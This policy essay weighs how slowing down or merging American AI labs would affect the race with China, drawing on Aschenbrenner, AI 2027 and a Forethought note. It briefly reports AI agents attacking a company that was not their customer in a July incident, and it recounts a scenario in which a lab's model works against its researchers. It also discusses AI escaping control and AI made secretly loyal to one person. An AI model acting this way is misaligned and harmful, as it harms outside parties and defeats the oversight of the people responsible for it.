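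These are one-time losses, however. If the limit kept American computing power from growing while China's grew, the lead would shrink further every year. The effect of limits on using AI in research is harder to estimate in months, because nobody knows how much AI will speed up research. The calculation also assumes that Chinese labs stay short of chips, so chip denial matters here for a reason other than the slack premise. It reduces how much of the lead American labs would lose by slowing down together.

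In the second scenario, American labs develop models as fast as before but test them longer before release. If drafting is worth about six months to China and the American labs hold their models for an extra six months, Chinese labs lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects the true gap, which includes unreleased models, to stay about the same or grow. A release delay isn't pacing, because the labs' private models keep improving. It would help against misuse by customers but not against accidents inside the labs, such as the one in July.

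This second estimate depends entirely on drafting, and there is little evidence of how large that effect is. IFP relied partly on experiments DeepSeek reported with R1. American labs are also making distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the protections hold, Chinese labs will fall further behind anyway, and delaying releases will slow them less. Copying may be hardest to stop in programming, where customers can see a model's actions even if its reasoning is hidden. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges with its models to a campaign by Alibaba that targeted software engineering and long tasks.

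ChinaTalk's second scenario also treats the American labs as one player. Chinese labs can learn from whichever strong American model is available. If Anthropic held a model back for six months while Google and OpenAI released theirs, Chinese labs would lose very little, and Anthropic would fall behind its American rivals. A delay protects the national lead only if all the leading American labs delay.

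A joint delay could also cause political trouble. American and Chinese public models might look nearly equal for a while, because six more months of waiting would use up most of a seven-month public lead before the lack of new American models to copy slowed Chinese labs. The government could see the private models, but investors and most of Congress would see only the public ones. A smaller apparent narrowing of the gap alarmed Washington after DeepSeek released R1.

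### Objections and replies

President Trump has rejected the main reason for slowing down, calling the idea that AI will take over the world a "HOAX". He has also cited the risk that China will catch up as a reason for lighter rules. Amodei replies that the United States has other ways of holding China back, and an advantage large enough to allow reasonable precautions. ChinaTalk's estimates support him on the size of the advantage, but they wouldn't persuade someone who thinks the danger is imaginary. The Business Times nonetheless reports that large Democratic gains in the midterm elections and growing public concern have made safety legislation more likely.

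David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, calls Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and their request for an exemption a pretext to build a cartel. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also fear that a waiver would strengthen the largest players. The worry is reasonable, because limiting everyone's speed tends to keep the leaders in front. It applies much more to a private agreement than to a law with public thresholds and outside testers, although big companies can influence laws too. It also doesn't fit the November delay well, because Anthropic gave up time on its own while Google carried on.

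Zuckerberg argues that labs already have a strong incentive to fix their models, since customers won't buy a dangerous product. That incentive works for harms that customers notice and suffer themselves. In July, though, OpenAI's agents attacked a company that was not the customer, and they ran on a model OpenAI hadn't released, so the market would have punished OpenAI only indirectly.

Chinese state media see the plan as a reaction to Chinese competition. China Daily compared it to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", and said that a global framework without China isn't really global. Amodei wants talks with China, and he has praised the hotline for reporting AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed in September to set up. But he is asking China to cooperate on safety with a country that is trying to widen its lead by denying China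 chips, and his plan includes no reward for cooperating.

Other critics think the plan is too weak. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna wants to ban AI that improves itself and make AI companies criminally liable. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are too great to give up, and that companies can build it safely. Thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour a pause by every relevant country, including China. If he would, he objects only to stopping while others continue, and each lab makes the same objection about its rivals.

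## Proposals to merge American labs into one project

A legal speed limit would leave the American labs as separate companies. Some people have proposed combining them, which would make it accurate to model the United States as one racer. The best-known proposals differ a good deal in how much they would combine.

### A joint venture, a set of contracts and a forced sale

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, described a government AI project in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expects a shock, such as AI that helps novices make bioweapons or proof of Chinese spies inside the labs, to alarm Washington around 2026 or 2027. Cloud companies, labs and the government would then form a joint venture, perhaps through defence contracts, and the labs would merge more or less voluntarily. Congress would spend trillions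 of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner presents a merger mainly as a prediction, though he also calls it the only sane option. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objects that Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI is imminent rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. But one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for a merger doesn't depend on exactly when AGI arrives. He argues that the labs have to coordinate if the United States wants to "spend" some of its lead on safety, because competition could otherwise push them all to keep racing. He doubts that regulation could keep up with a situation that changes every week.

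Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. This is the first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). The commission asked only for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and for a "DX rating", although the programme's name suggests one secret project. Suppliers have to fill DX-rated orders before any others. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had the rating, they would move ahead of ordinary customers but not ahead of each other. The programme would therefore give several racers more resources, which in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model can make a crowded race more dangerous.

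The commissioners approved the whole report unanimously, according to Cleveland (2024) in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*. But Congress often doesn't act on the advice of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, according to *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, by the trade lawyers at Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A year after the report, the commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opened with a proposal for a different merger, which would combine the federal offices that enforce export controls and sanctions.

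The AI Futures Project described a consolidation of American AI projects in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario with two endings, published in April 2025. In both endings, an invented American company, OpenBrain, is two months ahead of an invented Chinese one, DeepCent, when OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its best model is working against them. In the slowdown ending, a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain then loses ground to DeepCent, so the president uses the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry. He effectively shuts down the AGI projects of the top five trailing American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain.

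OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, while China has 10%. The president's purpose is to protect the lead over China rather than to stop American labs from racing each other. Even so, the slowdown uses up the lead, and a month later OpenBrain and DeepCent have models of similar ability. The AI Futures Project says this ending is not a recommendation.

### What Washington has done instead

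By December 2026 Washington had not merged any labs, but it had become much more involved with them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from June 2026, calls this "soft nationalization". The companies stay in private hands while the government gains more say over who can use their models and when.

Chatham House notes that by 2025 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each signed a separate agreement with the Defense Department. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, ExoBrain (2026) reported that the Pentagon had given the company until the end of that day to accept unrestricted military use. Otherwise, the Pentagon might label Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it comply. In *AI 2027*, the president instead uses this law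 to close companies.

In June, President Trump signed an order that rejects licensing and invites labs to voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. That month the government also temporarily restricted access to Claude Fable 5 because of a reported way to bypass its safeguards, after Amazon's cloud business alerted officials. The Cairo Review concludes that cloud companies, labs, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised the decision because nobody had settled who could make it.

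Officials and legislators have also raised the idea of public ownership. Trump showed interest in government stakes in leading labs after his administration had bought a stake in the chipmaker Intel. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" of superintelligent AI, and The Cairo Review interprets this language as contingency planning.

The government's own computers are no substitute for a merged lab. Trump's Genesis Mission of November 2025, which he compared to the Manhattan Project, connects the Energy Department's computers and data for scientific research rather than merging AI labs. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the largest of the department's planned AI machines will have 100,000 Nvidia chips. xAI opened a cluster with the same number of older chips in 2024.

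The accord that six companies signed in September also leaves them separate. Washington has mostly treated the labs as rival contractors, each with its own terms, and has given them another customer to compete for.

### What a merger would do to the race at home

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examine the consequences of a merger in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They start with the obvious benefit that a single project would have no Western rival to race against.

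The Armstrong race shows how large this benefit could be. In the example with two nearly level American labs, the risk of disaster at the highest enmity was 90%, with or without chip denial. If the two labs merge, the closest rival is the Chinese lab, 0.6 behind, and the risk falls to 40%. A merger helps when an American rival has the smallest D/e, which is also when chip denial doesn't reduce the risk. If enmity between the American labs were only 0.1, the Chinese lab would already have the smallest D/e, and merging the American labs would reduce the risk only by widening the lead over the Chinese lab.

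Davidson and Hadshar think merging the labs would bring less benefit than it seems, because teams inside one project could still race each other and the government could restrain separate labs with regulation. Rivalry also has good effects, because labs look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their competitors.

Some readers replied that each additional project is another chance for something to go wrong. Suppose each project independently has a 10% chance of building an AI that escapes control. With five projects, the risk that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. The labs use similar methods, so they would often fail or succeed together, and the risk with five projects would be lower than 41%. The reply is strongest if any lab's system can cause a disaster, and much weaker if only the first system matters.

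Davidson and Hadshar thought it "pretty feasible" to regulate away the worst of the racing between Western labs, but that confidence also looks less justified two years later. By December 2026 the labs had a voluntary accord, and Amodei was still asking Congress for a binding law. This strengthens the case for a merger somewhat, but a government that struggles to regulate several labs may also struggle to run one. Davidson and Hadshar themselves note that good versions of both arrangements depend on a competent government.

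### What a merger would do to the race with China

Pooling American chips should lengthen the national lead, which would let a single project slow down later. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain goes from twice to five times China's computing power, or about 1.3 doublings. The Institute for Progress's figures imply a little over three months of lead per doubling, so this would add roughly four months to the lead. Those figures describe research that people still direct, so they are only a rough guide to research done by AI.

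Four months is a small gain to weigh against the drawbacks of combining several companies. Davidson and Hadshar expect a merged project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive, and some readers of their note thought merging would slow AI progress massively. If merging took six months of the researchers' time, the lead would shrink.

Davidson and Hadshar think China would probably respond to a merger by speeding up, perhaps by merging its own labs, and by trying harder to steal the American model. It could also blockade Taiwan to slow the American project. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese labs depend on young engineers, open research and competition, so a state takeover could drive away the people Beijing needs. Beijing might take over the labs anyway if, for example, it saw evidence that American or allied labs had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still relied on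 private firms with different aims.

In the Armstrong example, the Chinese response would have to be very effective to cancel the reduction in risk from an American merger. If China narrowed its gap from 0.6 to 0.3 after the merger, the risk would be 70%, still less than the 90% with two American labs. China would have to get within 0.1, as close as the second American lab had been, to bring the risk back to 90%. However, the model leaves out attacks, which a merger could make more likely.

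Politics could also keep a merged project from using its lead to slow down. A government that had merged its labs to beat China would find it hard to explain a pause, even with a comfortable lead. Davidson and Hadshar list this among the reasons a merger might not slow development. The problem applies especially to the commission's programme, which is "dedicated to racing".

A single project might be easier to protect from theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, and Aschenbrenner thinks security alone makes a government project necessary. Davidson and Hadshar reply that the government could protect several labs, or require them to protect themselves, and that one big project would attract more serious attacks.

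### Concentration of power

Davidson and Hadshar object to a merger mainly because it would give too much power to too few people. Without competitors, a single project would have less reason to sell its best models, so the rest of society would get weaker ones. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice if someone trained the AI to be secretly loyal to one person. The project would also be closer to the White House than any of several labs could be, because there is only one president. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* goes further and warns that if AI improves itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice.

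Aschenbrenner sees private labs as the more dangerous choice. He thinks the head of a company with superintelligent AI could overthrow the government, whereas constitutions, courts and elections have restrained armies for centuries. He also argues that nobody keeps nuclear weapons in check by giving several companies their own arsenals.

But an army is restrained partly because its soldiers can refuse illegal orders. In *AI 2027*, this protection disappears once AI-controlled drones are stronger than human forces, because power then depends on who commands the AI. The scenario's safeguard is a committee of five to ten executives and as many officials, including the president. All of them must approve changes to the AI's rules, and each can read the others' conversations with it. This works only as long as the members obey the rules. Davidson and Hadshar asked what would stop a very powerful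 project from ignoring its checks, and said they hadn't seen a convincing answer.

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic could refuse certain military uses because it was a separate company, and its refusal made the disagreement public. The government might find another supplier, so the refusal may not prevent those uses. But in a merged project under government command, no separate company could refuse.

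Davidson and Hadshar say it is very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would probably be bad. That guess depends partly on their estimate that the chance of disaster from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher has more reason to accept concentrated power in exchange for an end to domestic racing.

They also reject the claim that a merger is bound to happen. Rising costs favour fewer labs but not necessarily one, since two projects can both be profitable if revenue is more than double the cost of training. Governments can work with companies through contracts instead of combining them. Events up to December 2026 fit this view, although Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028.

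The AI Futures Project has since recommended nearly the opposite of its own scenario. The group's July 2026 plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Companies in several countries would develop AI openly, under a slowdown that America and China could verify. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, calls a joint regulatory regime with China its linchpin. The plan would restrain the American labs without putting one group in charge, but unlike a merger, it needs China's agreement.

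### What one project would have to control

America would act as a single racer only if the project controlled the things that let its members race. The proposals cover these to very different degrees:

| | Chips | Staff | Release decisions | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Pooled | Core team at one secure site | Government chain of command | Companies sell civilian products later |
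| The commission | Priority orders for each contractor | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| *AI 2027* | Half the world's supply in one company | Rival executives join the leadership | Joint committee | Not specified |
| Policy in 2026 | Separate | Separate | Companies, with voluntary early access for the government | Separate |

In *AI 2027*, American companies together have 70% of the world's computing power. OpenBrain has 50% after the forced sale, which leaves 20% with other American companies, twice China's share. Unless the government also banned other companies from training advanced models, a new American rival could start with more chips than DeepCent.

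A rival to the merged project would need researchers, and AI researchers have left to compete before, as when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Aschenbrenner expects the project to restrict its staff's freedom to leave, partly to prevent spying. The restriction would also keep them from founding competitors. It would be a heavy demand on people who had joined private companies, and some might resign before it took effect.

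Whether a merged project could stop would depend on who controlled its release decisions. The Fable 5 episode shows that this control is unsettled even for one company's model. If the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the former labs could each approve a release but none could block one, the project would be no more careful than its least careful member.

Whether the former labs still want to beat each other depends on how they share profits. If Google and OpenAI each owned half of a joint venture and had no other AI business, neither would lose anything when the other's researchers made a breakthrough. In the Armstrong race model, their enmity toward each other would be zero. If they kept separate products built on a shared model, each would again gain by releasing first. The companies in Aschenbrenner's proposal would return to the civilian market after the dangerous period, so they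 would have a reason to keep their best ideas to themselves until then. Government stakes like those Trump has discussed wouldn't reduce this rivalry much, because a public share in both companies gives neither company a share in the other.

Davidson and Hadshar suggest a narrower merger, in which the central project would only do pretraining and safety tests, and private companies would adapt its models and sell them. The companies would still compete for customers, but not to train the most dangerous systems. This would also leave more power outside the project, though the government could later take that power too.

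### Rivalries that would remain

Government ownership has not ended competition inside American weapons programmes. In 1952 the government set up a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore, partly to compete with Los Alamos. Later that decade the Army and the Air Force built rival missiles, Jupiter and Thor. A merged AI project could likewise have one team working for the intelligence agencies and another for the Pentagon, competing to be the first to impress the president.

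Aschenbrenner expects the labs to deal with the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Those companies merged their government rocket launches into a joint venture in 2006 but kept competing for aircraft, and in 2025 Boeing beat Lockheed to the contract for the F-47 fighter. A contractor that loses such a competition can bid for the next one, so contractors may have much lower enmity than labs that expect one of them to win everything. Contractors could still cut corners to meet a deadline.

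Allied countries are harder to include in an American merger because they would have to consent. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Aschenbrenner wants Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO members to join. He would base the arrangement on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb. In *AI 2027*, the United States keeps its allies out and gives a few of them limited access to older models, and the allies are furious when they find out.

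Some allies might then build their own project. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a joint project for "bridge powers", countries outside the American–Chinese contest, with Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as precedents. European companies are 6 to 12 months behind the best models, and Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI computing power. An allied project that far behind would put less pressure on the American leader than a Chinese lab equally far behind, because it would have little to fear from an American victory. But if any lab's system can cause a disaster, the allied project would add another source of risk, even if the governments behind it were friendly.
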